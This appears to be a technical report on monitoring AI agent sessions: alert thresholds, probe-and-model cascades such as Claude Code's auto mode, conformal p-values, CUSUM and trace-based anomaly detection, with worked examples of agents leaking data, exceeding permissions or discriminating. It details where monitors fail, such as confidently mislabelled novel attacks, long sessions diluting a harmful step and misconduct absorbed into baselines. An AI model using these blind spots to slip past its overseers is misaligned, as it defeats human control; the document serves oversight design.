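Separate thresholds for each harm can miss a session that carries a small risk of several harms. Suppose a session has a 0.1% chance of damaging the database and a 0.0015% chance of leaking the source code. Both probabilities are below their thresholds, but the expected losses are 30 and 45 dollars, and the total of 75 dollars exceeds the 60 dollar cost of an audit. A company that can estimate the separate probabilities should compare the total expected loss with the cost of an audit.

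For the worst harms, the threshold can fall so low that the score no longer matters. Suppose 20 sessions a day upload code to an address outside the company, and one such upload in a thousand is a leak. Each session then has a 0.1% chance of being a leak before any monitor scores it, which is fifty times the threshold for that harm. The company should audit all 20 under a hard rule, which sends every session containing a certain act to audit, whatever its score.

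Auto mode has a list of such acts, but it blocks them instead of sending them to an auditor. According to gu-log (2026), a website that summarised Anthropic's account of the design, there are more than 20 default rules. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing the boundary of what the user has marked as internal, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Some routine acts are exempt, such as installing software that the project already lists as required.

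A hard rule works only if the act is rare and someone anticipated it. If 2,000 sessions a day uploaded code to outside addresses, the rule would flag far more sessions than reviewers could audit. Sessions flagged by the rule also count toward the same 200 audits, so 20 uploads leave 180 audits for sessions the monitor flags by score.

### How two stages multiply

A cascade of monitors can meet the threshold even if no single monitor does. The cheap first monitor can raise many false alarms because its flags only lead to a check by a more expensive one. Suppose the company's stage-one monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Of the sessions passed to stage two, the second monitor flags 80% of those that warrant an audit and 2% of the harmless ones.

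| | Sessions warranting audit | Harmless sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 50 | 99,950 |
| Passed on by stage one | 47.5 | about 5,000 |
| Flagged by stage two | 38 | about 100 |

The reviewers get 138 flags a day, of which 28% are real. The cascade as a whole has a detection rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it finds eight more of the 50 sessions than the strict trigger for about the same number of false flags. The expensive monitor reads 5% of the traffic. If it costs 100 times as much per session as the cheap one, the whole cascade costs about 6% as much as running the expensive monitor on everything.

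This arithmetic assumes that the stage-two rates apply to the sessions that stage one passes on, but developers usually test a monitor on ordinary traffic. Rates from those tests can be used here only if the two stages make errors independently. They probably don't, because different monitors often flag the same harmless sessions.

Reviewers get more false flags when both stages tend to flag the same harmless sessions. If stage two falsely flags 2% of ordinary harmless traffic, that is about 2,000 sessions, and in the worst case all of them are among the 5,000 that stage one also flagged. The reviewers would then get 2,000 false flags a day instead of 100. Overlapping misses do no harm. If the 5% that stage one misses are sessions that stage two would have missed anyway, the detection rate is 80%, slightly better than with independent errors. A company should therefore measure stage two's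 false alarm rate on the sessions that stage one flags before it relies on multiplying the two stages' rates.

Overlapping misses matter when a company runs two monitors and flags a session if either monitor does. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on 344 harmful requests. In 15 pairs, the monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. With each pair's combined false alarm rate capped at 1%, no pair using this rule missed fewer requests than the best single monitor, which missed 153. All seven together missed 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to keep total false alarms down.

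Claude Code's auto mode is a working cascade that, in tests, raised fewer false alarms than its first stage alone but missed more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as an answer to approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" all day stop paying attention. According to gu-log's summary of the test results, stage one wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full cascade wrongly flagged 0.4%. The miss rate rose from 6.6% at stage one to 17% for the full cascade on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial cases of data theft.

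With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate is per action, not per session. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 40 actions would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. That may be acceptable when a blocked agent can try something else, but if each false alarm went to an auditor, the company would have about 15,000 of them to review a day.

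### Three cascades that begin with a probe

A probe takes the least compute of the options for stage one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. Three research teams have published cascades of this kind. All three cascades screen conversations or requests instead of full agent sessions, so their numbers may not apply to agents.

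McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those seeking medical or investment advice. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor detected 55%, so neither is sufficient as the only monitor. The paper also tested a cascade, in which the probe scored every conversation and passed a fixed share to a language model, whose score was then averaged with the probe's. With one fine-tuned model, a cascade that passed on 40% of the conversations performed as well as the model alone did on all of them.

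McKenzie and colleagues sent the second monitor the conversations whose scores were closest to the median, because the probe was imperfectly calibrated and a score of 0.5 didn't mark its point of greatest uncertainty. This suited their tests, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. The same method would fail at the company in the example, where the median session is harmless. The second monitor would receive routine sessions instead of the suspicious ones, which have the highest scores.

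Google's design works better with rare events. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. A request that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold gets a flag, and a language model decides the rest. This cascade sent about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than either the probe or the model alone. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide and most of them overlapped.

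Kramár and colleagues set the probe's own threshold with a version of the cost rule, minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and only 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, where an occasional false alarm was acceptable. These weights apply to rates, so the weight of a single error depends on how many sessions of each kind there are. At the company's base rate, there are about 2,000 harmless sessions for each one that warrants an audit. The same weights would then imply that a single miss is 200 times as bad as a single false alarm on ordinary traffic, even though the false alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. In the example with 60 and 30,000 dollars, a miss is 500 times as bad.

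Anthropic's cascade looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, the first stage was a small language model that read all the traffic, passed on about 10% of it, and accounted for 77% of the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, which cut the cost to about an eighth. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a language model, and the final score is weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the model. They also found that the probe's scores correlated less with those of a language-model classifier than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, which makes the probe useful to combine with a language model.

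In a month of production traffic from December 2025, this cascade flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes true and false flags, so the false alarm rate can't have been much higher. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the cascade and found one serious weakness.

| | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed to the second monitor | A fixed share near the median score | Scores between two thresholds, about 8% | Scores above one threshold, about 5.5% |
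| Final verdict on those cases | Average of both scores | The second monitor's verdict | Weighted average of both scores |
| Cost for similar or better results | A half to a third of the language model alone | About 1/50 of Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | About 1/40 of Anthropic's earlier single classifier |

In all three cascades, a case that gets a confidently low score from the probe never reaches the second monitor, so the design depends on the probe giving uncertain scores to the cases it gets wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade where this failed. Its first stage used word and character frequencies to recognise attacks, and on familiar kinds it settled 80% of cases with high accuracy. But 72% of attacks from sources it hadn't been trained on were confidently labelled harmless and went no further. Some of the classifiers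 used in this stage had gone through a standard calibration step, but calibration on familiar cases doesn't guarantee calibration on new ones. Changing the threshold won't help much if the new cases score as low as ordinary traffic.

### Checking a low false alarm rate

A company that needs a false alarm rate below 0.1% has to test its trigger on thousands of harmless sessions. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 harmless sessions would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So if a trigger raises no false alarms in 3,000 sessions, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. When a test produces no false alarms, dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives the approximate upper limit on the rate. One false alarm in the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

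Most public tests are too small for this. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors, and the best detected 93% to 96% of harmful content. But its content moderation set contained only 300 harmless requests. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, which for the company would mean 1,000 false flags a day. Waibl and colleagues ran the evaluation five times, but repeated runs on the same requests can't show how a monitor would treat new ones.

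The test takes less work than it sounds, because nobody has to read all 3,000 sessions. The company can sample them at random from its own traffic, run the trigger on them, and audit only those it flags. One or two of the sessions will probably warrant an audit, and flagging those isn't a false alarm. The sessions need to be independent, so 3,000 runs of the same nightly job would provide very little evidence. They also need to be different from the sessions the company used to choose the threshold.

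A good trigger can still fail the test. One with an actual false alarm rate of 0.05% has only about a 22% chance of producing no flags in 3,000 sessions. The 95% confidence applies only to a threshold chosen beforehand, so it no longer holds if a company raises the threshold after a failure and retests on the same sessions. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) derive a limit on the false alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so a company can compare them all before choosing one.

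### Conformal p-values

Bates and colleagues also describe a way to put any monitor's scores on a common scale without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The company keeps a calibration set of *n* harmless sessions that played no part in training the monitor. For a new session, it counts how many of them have a score at least as high. The conformal p-value is

(1 + that number) / (*n* + 1).

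If four sessions in a calibration set of 10,000 score at least as high as a new session, the new session's p-value is 5 / 10,001, or about 0.05%. A harmless session drawn from the same traffic has at most a 0.05% chance of getting a p-value that low. The probability that the new session is harmless is a different number, because it also depends on the base rate of harmful sessions.

With 100,000 sessions a day, about 50 harmless ones will have a p-value that low by chance. Reviewers care about the share of flags that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the false discovery rate as the expected value of that share, so a false discovery rate of 50% means an expected precision of 50%. The usual way to control this rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The company picks a target rate, ranks the day's sessions from lowest p-value to highest, and flags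 the longest acceptable list from the top of the ranking. A list of *k* sessions is acceptable if its highest p-value is no more than *k* times the target rate divided by the total number of sessions that day.

Suppose the target is 50% and the calibration set has 10,000 sessions. Of the 50 sessions that warrant an audit, 40 score higher than every session in the calibration set. Further down the ranking, each 0.01% increase in the p-value adds about ten harmless sessions. At 80 flags, the highest p-value is 0.04%, which is also the limit for a list of that length. The procedure stops there, with 40 true flags and about 40 false ones, well within the reviewers' capacity.

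A small calibration set can make this impossible. With 1,000 sessions, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.1%, and at least 200 sessions would have to reach it before the procedure could flag any of them. On a typical day, about 100 harmless sessions would reach it by chance, along with at most 50 that warrant an audit, so the procedure would flag nothing, however extreme the scores of the real cases were.

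The calibration set also has to exclude sessions that warrant an audit. A random sample of 10,000 of the company's sessions would include about five of them. If those five had high scores, new cases would have to score even higher to get the lowest p-values, and the procedure would flag too few sessions.

Even with a clean calibration set, the guarantee is an average over all the sets the company might have drawn, and the company has only one. With 10,000 sessions a day and a p-value cutoff of 0.1%, it expects 100 false flags a day, but depending on the set it drew, the real average could be anywhere from about 50 to 170. The p-values also depend on one another, because every session is compared with the same set. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works on average despite this dependence. They also show that a common test for whether a batch contains anything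 unusual can give too many false alarms. With three times as many new sessions as calibration sessions, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. Their stricter p-values hold for the particular calibration set with a chosen level of confidence, but can detect fewer unusual sessions.

### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that new harmless sessions resemble the ones used for calibration. When they don't, a threshold can flag more or fewer harmless sessions than intended. In Karne's tests, thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real chats. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones. The WildChat messages were 46% English and the LMSYS ones 79%, and 28% of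 the LMSYS messages contained markers where someone had removed personal details. Either difference could have affected the scores.

If the company's false alarm rate rose by the same factor, its 100 false flags a day would become 200 to 360, which could take up all the reviewers' time. A classifier can also flag less than expected. One of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues set to flag 0.1% of WildChat flagged only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic, so the threshold was stricter than intended and may have let through more of what it was meant to catch.

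Length is a particular problem for agents, whose sessions are long. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests and then tested them on very long ones. A probe that averaged its readings over the whole text missed 14% of the short attacks but 99% of the long ones, where a few harmful lines barely changed the average. Another design, which used the highest readings, missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless requests, compared with about 1% of short ones. Better designs kept both error rates low on long requests without being trained on them.

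The company should calibrate the threshold on its own recent sessions and recalibrate whenever the agents, their tasks or their users change. It can also monitor the share of sessions that get flagged. If that share triples in a week, reviewers need to audit some of the extra flags to learn whether misconduct has increased or harmless work has started to look different.

### Adding up small signs

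A threshold on each session misses an agent that is slightly suspicious every day. One remedy is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The company keeps a running total for each agent. After every session, it adds the session's score minus an allowance, and resets the total to zero if it has fallen below zero. When the total passes a limit, the company flags the agent.

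In the invoice agent example, the threshold for a single session is 6, and ordinary sessions score about 2. The company sets the allowance at 3, between the ordinary score and the level it wants to detect, and the limit for the total at 6.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

No session reaches the threshold of 6, but the running total passes its limit at the sixth session. A single high score would not have had this effect. With scores of 2, 5, 2 and 2, the total would have risen from 0 to 2, then fallen to 1 and back to 0. Without the reset to zero, months of ordinary sessions would build up a large negative total, and the agent could misbehave for a long time before the total climbed back.

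In Anthropic's cascade, Cunningham and colleagues instead combine the probe's scores over time with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that one unusually high score doesn't flag a whole conversation. But an average can never be higher than the highest score that went into it. In the example, it would stay below 6 no matter how long the agent kept scoring 4 and 5.

The company can choose the limit by running CUSUM on past harmless sessions and counting the false flags. It needs to count them separately for each user, because CUSUM also adds up the monitor's errors. If a user's harmless work always scores 4, perhaps because the documents are in a language the monitor handles badly, the total rises by 1 each session and CUSUM flags the user's agent every seven sessions.

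## Statistical anomaly detection on agent activity

A threshold needs a score, and few companies have enough confirmed cases of misconduct to build one from examples. Anomaly detection builds the score from ordinary activity, which is plentiful because almost all sessions are harmless. It estimates what normal sessions look like and scores each new session by how far it departs from them. But the score measures only how unusual a session is, and most unusual sessions don't warrant an audit.

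### Building a picture of normal activity

The company first chooses a comparison group, the sessions it will compare a new one against. For the invoice agent, this could be the agent's own past sessions, those of other agents that pay invoices, or those of every agent in the company. Suppose the agent usually makes 8 payments a day but makes 40 on the last day of the month. That looks extreme compared with its own past, but ordinary if other invoice agents also pay 30 to 50 bills at the end of the month. Compared with all the company's agents, most of which write code, making any payment is unusual.

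Mixing different kinds of work in one group can reverse the meaning of a signal. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) analysed twelve public collections of agent runs. In SWE-agent, a collection of coding runs, failed runs looped back to earlier steps about twice as often as successful ones (55 times against 25), but in a collection of web-browsing runs, the successful ones looped back more (10 times against 6). The underlying AI model mattered less. When four models did the same customer service tasks, a single map of possible steps covered all their runs.

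A narrow comparison group matches the agent more closely but leaves fewer sessions for estimating the baseline. A new agent has no past sessions to compare against, and an agent whose user belongs to a small group may look anomalous because the baseline contains few similar sessions.

Next, the company turns each session into features, such as the number of files the agent opened, the order of its steps, or a numerical summary of its reasoning. The choice of features limits what the detector can find. If the only feature is the number of payments, the detector can't distinguish a payment to a thief from any other payment. Stanford lecture slides on anomaly detection in security advise aggregating features over suitable intervals. For example, payments per day may vary less than payments per session.

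Fitting means estimating the typical values and their spread from the baseline. If invoice agents make 8 payments a day on average with a standard deviation of 2, a day with 14 payments is three standard deviations above the mean and scores 3. The company can then set a threshold on that score, for instance by converting it to a conformal p-value.

### Unusual counts

A session measured on more than one feature can be plotted as a point on a graph and scored by its distance from other points. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) uses such a graph for network traffic, with each session's volume on one axis and its duration on the other.

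Suppose an agent's last five sessions lasted 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes and sent 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 megabytes, respectively. A new session lasts 10 minutes and sends 5 megabytes. Both numbers are within the normal range, but the combination is unusual. If ten minutes counts as much as one megabyte, each past session is 1.4 units from its nearest neighbour, while the new one is 2.8 units from its nearest neighbour. Someone has to decide how to weigh minutes against megabytes, though, and a different choice would change these distances.

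An isolation forest avoids that decision. It picks a feature at random, splits the sessions at a random value, and keeps splitting until every session is alone. Unusual sessions need fewer splits. If nine sessions contacted between one and three outside addresses and a tenth contacted 40, a random split between 1 and 40 has a 95% chance of isolating the tenth session. The software repeats the whole process many times and averages the number of splits for each session.

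Both methods ignore order, so an agent that pays a supplier before checking it has the same counts as one that checks first.

### Unusual sequences of steps

Cho and colleagues model which step usually follows which. They label each step, for example as "search", "edit" or "submit", and treat the latest step as the agent's current state. Their software counts how often each step followed each state and drops most of the transitions that occurred only once. The result is an automaton, a map of states with arrows to the steps that can come next. Each of the twelve collections needed only 7 to 43 states.

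The software scores each step by its surprise, −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability of that step given the current state. Suppose that after opening an invoice, the invoice agent checked the supplier's record 90% of the time, asked the user a question 9% of the time, and changed the bank details 1% of the time. The surprises are 0.15, 3.5 and 6.6 bits. The software adds one to every count so that a step that never occurred in the baseline does not have infinite surprise.

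Averaging surprise over a session can hide a single strange step. If the other steps all have a surprise of 0.15 bits, one step with 6.6 bits raises the average to 0.31 in a 40-step session but only to 0.17 in a 400-step session. Cho and colleagues therefore also use the highest surprise in the session and the share of steps with high surprise.

This kind of model uses only the latest step as its current state, so it can't connect a change of bank details with a payment ten steps later. When Cho and colleagues also included the step before that, their predictions got slightly worse on average. If a company already knows which sequence it is worried about, such as a refusal followed by a second attempt, it is better off looking for that sequence directly.

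### Drift over weeks

Other changes only become visible across many sessions. Suppose an agent runs 200 sessions a week and contacts an unfamiliar address in 2% of them, or about four. One week it does so in ten. If nothing had changed, the chance of ten or more would be about 0.7%. For a single agent, that is fairly strong evidence of a change, but a company that ran the same test on 1,000 unchanged agents would get about seven such results every week. For a smaller change that persists, CUSUM works better because it adds up the weekly excesses over the expected count.

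*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a drift test for the written reasoning of agents at financial institutions. The test could in principle catch an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons than before. Software converts the reasoning in each session to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For the highest-risk agents, it averages the embeddings of 500 approved sessions and compares the result with the average of the latest 100. The drift score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is zero if they point in the same direction.

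The threshold for this test has to account for the sizes of the samples being compared, which are 500 approved sessions and 100 sessions in operation. One common approach is to split the approved sessions in half and measure how far apart the two averages usually are, but this understates the variation because an average of 100 sessions is noisier than an average of 250. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in operation, which is 50% more. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a threshold based on halves flagged about 90% of normal high-risk agents, although the target was 5%. They corrected the threshold by repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved sessions.

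With the correction, the test separated all ten normal agents from the seven with added drift. This supports the correction but doesn't establish that the test works on real agents, because the simulation used random numbers in place of reasoning and the drift was large.

An update to the AI model can also change how an agent writes, even if its conduct stays the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent after every update, discard its baseline and build a new one. This is safe but disruptive, because a company whose agents all use one model would have to suspend all of them at once.

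### Classifiers under the same name

Many papers use "anomaly detection" to mean a classifier trained on labelled examples of good and bad sessions. Because the classifier looks for whatever distinguished the bad examples from the good ones, it can miss a very unusual session that resembles neither. A true anomaly detector would flag that session.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a classifier, although the name is short for "trajectory anomaly detection". Liu and colleagues started with about 34,000 sound runs covering 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated robot control. They inserted a fault into a step of each run, then used a language model to write what the agent might have done next. The faults included errors in reasoning or action, needless repetition, and continuing with a task that was impossible or already finished.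 This produced 31,742 usable faulty runs, which they paired with the originals for a total of 63,484 runs.

After training on 90% of these runs, a small language model detected 82.5% of the faults in the other 10%, with a precision of 82.9%. It found the exact step and described the fault acceptably in about 54% of cases, while general models without this training did so in less than 10%. Some of its success may come from recognising the style of the language model that wrote the rest of each faulty run, because the normal runs contain no such text. When Liu and colleagues withheld the robot tasks from training, detection on them was almost as good. But the faulty robot runs were written in the same way, so this result doesn't rule out that explanation.

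Cho and colleagues tested classifiers trained on labelled successes and failures, and an anomaly score that used no labels. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The classifiers reached 0.94 on telecom customer service and 0.80 on the SWE-agent coding runs. The anomaly score reached 0.75 on SWE-agent and 0.65 on SWE-smith, a second coding collection. It still depended partly on prior knowledge of failure, because it treated excess looping as suspicious. That assumption would have been wrong for the web-browsing runs.

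### From failed tasks to rare misconduct

Cho and colleagues also tested a simple monitor on the SWE-agent runs, in which agents tried to fix reported software problems. The monitor used only the cycle rate, a measure of how much a run loops through earlier steps. At the strictest threshold, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of the runs it flagged had failed.

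That precision is much less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every run would have given a precision of 84.3%, the share of runs that failed. About 63 of the 400 test runs succeeded, and the published percentages imply that the looser threshold flagged about 45 of them. The strictest threshold flagged none of the 63, but with so few successful runs, its true false alarm rate could be almost 5%.

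At the much lower base rate of the company in the example, the same detection and false alarm rates would give these results.

| | Looser cycle threshold | Strictest cycle threshold | TrajAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed or faulty runs in the test | 84.3% | 84.3% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 85.2% | 11.3% | 82.5% |
| Published precision | 86.4% | 100% | 82.9% |
| Implied false alarm rate | about 71% | 0% to 5% | about 17% |
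| True flags a day at the company | 43 | 6 | 41 |
| False flags a day at the company | about 71,000 | 0 to 4,700 | about 17,000 |

Even this is generous, because it assumes the monitors would detect misconduct as well as they detect failed tasks and faulty steps. A coding agent loops when it is stuck, but an agent can send a customer list to the wrong person in three steps, without looping or making an error, and still complete its task.

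A high failure rate can also make an anomaly ranking look better than it is. The ten SWE-agent runs with the highest anomaly scores had all failed, but ten runs picked at random would all have failed about 18% of the time. On SWE-smith, where far fewer runs failed, only two of the top ten were failures.

The collection closest to misconduct is ATBench, with 1,000 runs labelled safe or unsafe in roughly equal numbers. A classifier using the automaton's features reached an AUROC of 0.89 on it. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so this is better evidence than a precision figure. But it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag more runs than reviewers could check. The test set of 200 runs contained only about 100 safe ones, far too few to establish a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

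### Why network security made little use of it

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few network operators used them. Sommer and Paxson asked why machine learning had worked so much better for tasks such as filtering spam and recommending products. They argued that finding attacks is a different kind of problem. Most of their reasons also apply to agents, though some apply more strongly than others.

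Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble earlier examples. A spam filter has plenty of spam to learn from, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as suspect. Agent activity is too varied for a baseline to cover every kind of harmless behaviour, as this closed-world approach requires. In the SWE-agent collection, 82% of runs followed a path that no other run took.

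Errors also do more harm in security. A poor product recommendation does a shop almost no harm, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The same is true of agents if anomaly flags go straight to reviewers, but errors matter much less if the flags go to a second AI monitor. This part of the argument has weakened most, because network operators in 2010 had no cheap software that could read an odd event and judge whether it made sense.

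Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between learning that activity is unusual and understanding what it means. Agent sessions narrow that gap because they include the user's request and often the agent's reasoning in plain language. An automaton can identify the step that raised the score, while an isolation forest that combines 50 counts gives a reviewer less explanation. The Stanford slides recommend adding background information to each alert so that an analyst can inspect it faster.

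Network traffic varies so much that it is hard to establish a stable baseline. How much an agent's activity varies depends on its job. An agent that only pays invoices is probably easier to model than a general assistant. Cho and colleagues found 1,730 different paths among 2,000 SWE-agent runs, but only 827 among 8,337 web-browsing runs. In the three collections where they measured it, knowing the previous step removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one.

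Testing was another obstacle, because privacy concerns kept researchers from getting realistic network data. Testing is hard for agents for similar reasons. Public datasets of agent activity mostly record whether a task succeeded, the faults in TrajAD are artificial, and companies can't readily publish their customers' sessions.

Together, these reasons count heavily against a single detector that covers every kind of agent and alerts people directly, but much less against a detector that covers one kind of agent and sends its flags to an AI monitor.

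### Misconduct that nobody has labelled

The Stanford slides, which cite Sommer and Paxson, recommend classification over outlier detection. But a classifier needs examples, and there are none for kinds of misconduct that haven't happened yet. Before July 2026, for example, a company was unlikely to have labelled sessions like those of the Hugging Face breach. The cascade that Majhi and colleagues tested had the same difficulty with attacks from unfamiliar sources.

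TrajAD's result on the robot tasks doesn't resolve this objection, because the classifier had been trained on the same three types of fault, even though the tasks were new to it. To test the classifier on new misconduct, Liu and colleagues would have had to leave a type of fault out of the training data.

Anomaly detection can catch a new kind of misconduct, but only if the misconduct changes one of the features the detector measures. Agents that exchange thousands of messages will stand out if the company counts messages between agents, but may look normal if it counts only files and payments. The company doesn't have to label misconduct in advance, but someone still has to guess what kind of trace it might leave.

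This is a good reason to run an anomaly detector alongside a classifier, if the company's reviewers can handle the extra flags. The company could send the 1,000 most unusual sessions each day to an AI monitor. If that monitor flagged 2% of the harmless ones, as stage two did in the earlier cascade, reviewers would get about 20 more false flags a day. The number could be higher, because the AI monitor may also make more mistakes on unusual sessions.

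### Harm that looks ordinary

Some misconduct does not change the features that anomaly detection measures. For example, a landlord's agent that discriminates by surname reads applications and sends replies in normal numbers and in the usual order, and it behaves consistently from week to week.

Cho and colleagues found something similar with failed tasks. In the customer service collections, successful and failed runs produced automata with identical structures: the failing agents took the same steps as the successful ones, but at different frequencies. Across the labelled collections, a run's degree of fit to the automaton predicted failure no better than chance.

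Lowering the threshold doesn't help in such cases. The landlord's sessions lie in the middle of the normal range, so the company would have to flag roughly half of all sessions to reach them. To find them, a monitor has to examine what the sessions contain, such as who was rejected and why.

### Misconduct in the baseline

Misconduct that was already common when the company collected its baseline, like the unauthorised visits to the payroll folder, gets a low score. If agents opened the folder 30% of the time after reaching a certain step, opening it has a surprise of only 1.7 bits, compared with 6.6 bits if they did so 1% of the time.

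The SWE-agent automaton is an extreme example, because more than 80% of the runs in that collection had failed. Cho and colleagues also built an automaton from the successful runs alone, and it had only 9 states, compared with 25 for the failed runs. Against a baseline of successes, the other 16 states would have counted as anomalies. Part of the difference may be due to there being five times as many failed runs.

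A narrow comparison group makes contamination of the baseline more likely to matter. If the 50 sessions a day that warrant an audit are spread across the company, they make up 0.05% of the baseline and barely affect it. But if 40 of them come from one department that runs 400 sessions a day, they make up 10% of that department's baseline. Comparing it with similar departments could reveal the problem, unless they share it. That is a real possibility with agents, because hundreds of them may run on the same AI model and acquire the same bad habit in a single update.

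If the company refits its detector every week on the latest sessions, misconduct that grows slowly can become part of the baseline before the detector flags it. A fixed baseline avoids this but goes out of date as the agents' work changes. The company can score sessions against both baselines and investigate any that look normal against the recent one but unusual against the fixed one.

A company can also check the baseline before using it. Narayanan and Nagaraj require the baseline to cover the agent's documented tasks, including rare cases, and want people to approve at least 10% of the reasoning in it. For the highest-risk agents, that means reading 50 of the 500 sessions. A behavior that appears in 5% of the baseline sessions has about an 8% chance of being absent from those 50, but the chance rises to about 60% for one that appears in 1%. The reviewers also need to know what each agent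 had permission to do.

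## Human judgement of suspicion compared with statistical scores

People have three jobs in an escalation system: noticing that something is odd, weighing it against everything else in the session, and deciding what a flagged case means. In the invoice example, people have to notice that the bank details changed an hour before the payment, judge how much that matters when the firm has used the supplier for years, then ring the supplier and decide whether to close the case.

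Most research comparing human judgement with statistics tests how well each weighs evidence, and a simple formula usually does this at least as well as an expert. This research doesn't show that formulas are also better at noticing suspicious activity or deciding whether to escalate it.

### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared human judgement with statistical prediction in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In what he called the clinical method, a person considers a case and makes a judgement, while the statistical method applies a fixed rule, such as an equation, to the same information. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would violate parole. The statistical method did about as well as the clinical method, or better, in all but one.

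By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared human predictions with those made by formulas. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the person. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed the studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, but people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Formulas kept their advantage even when the judges were more experienced, and people did relatively worse when they had interview material.

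People are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. Using an equation to combine it matters more than which equation is used. An equation gives the same weight to the same fact every time, while a person's weighting shifts with tiredness, mood and the last case they saw.

Experts who see a formula's answer can still be less accurate than the formula alone. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study of brain disease in which a rule correctly classified 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians working from the same test results got 58% right. When they also saw the rule's conclusion, they got 75% right.

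These findings may not fully apply to AI agents, for two reasons. A formula has to be built from past cases with known outcomes, and a company has none for a kind of misconduct it hasn't seen. Most of the studies also gave the human judges and the formula the same file, whereas an auditor can call people to find out more.

### Suspicion in the street

Research on police stops is closer to the problem of flagging agents, because an officer stops someone on suspicion and soon learns whether it was right. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied 760,502 stops in New York City between 2008 and 2012 in which the police suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. They fitted a statistical model to about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010 and used it to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 later stops. The model used only what an officer could have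 known beforehand, such as the place, the time and the reasons the officer gave.

In 43% of the later stops, the chance of finding a weapon was 1% or less. The 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance would have recovered half of the weapons, so their success rate was about eight times the average. To recover 90% of the weapons, which were usually knives, the police would have needed to make 58% of the stops.

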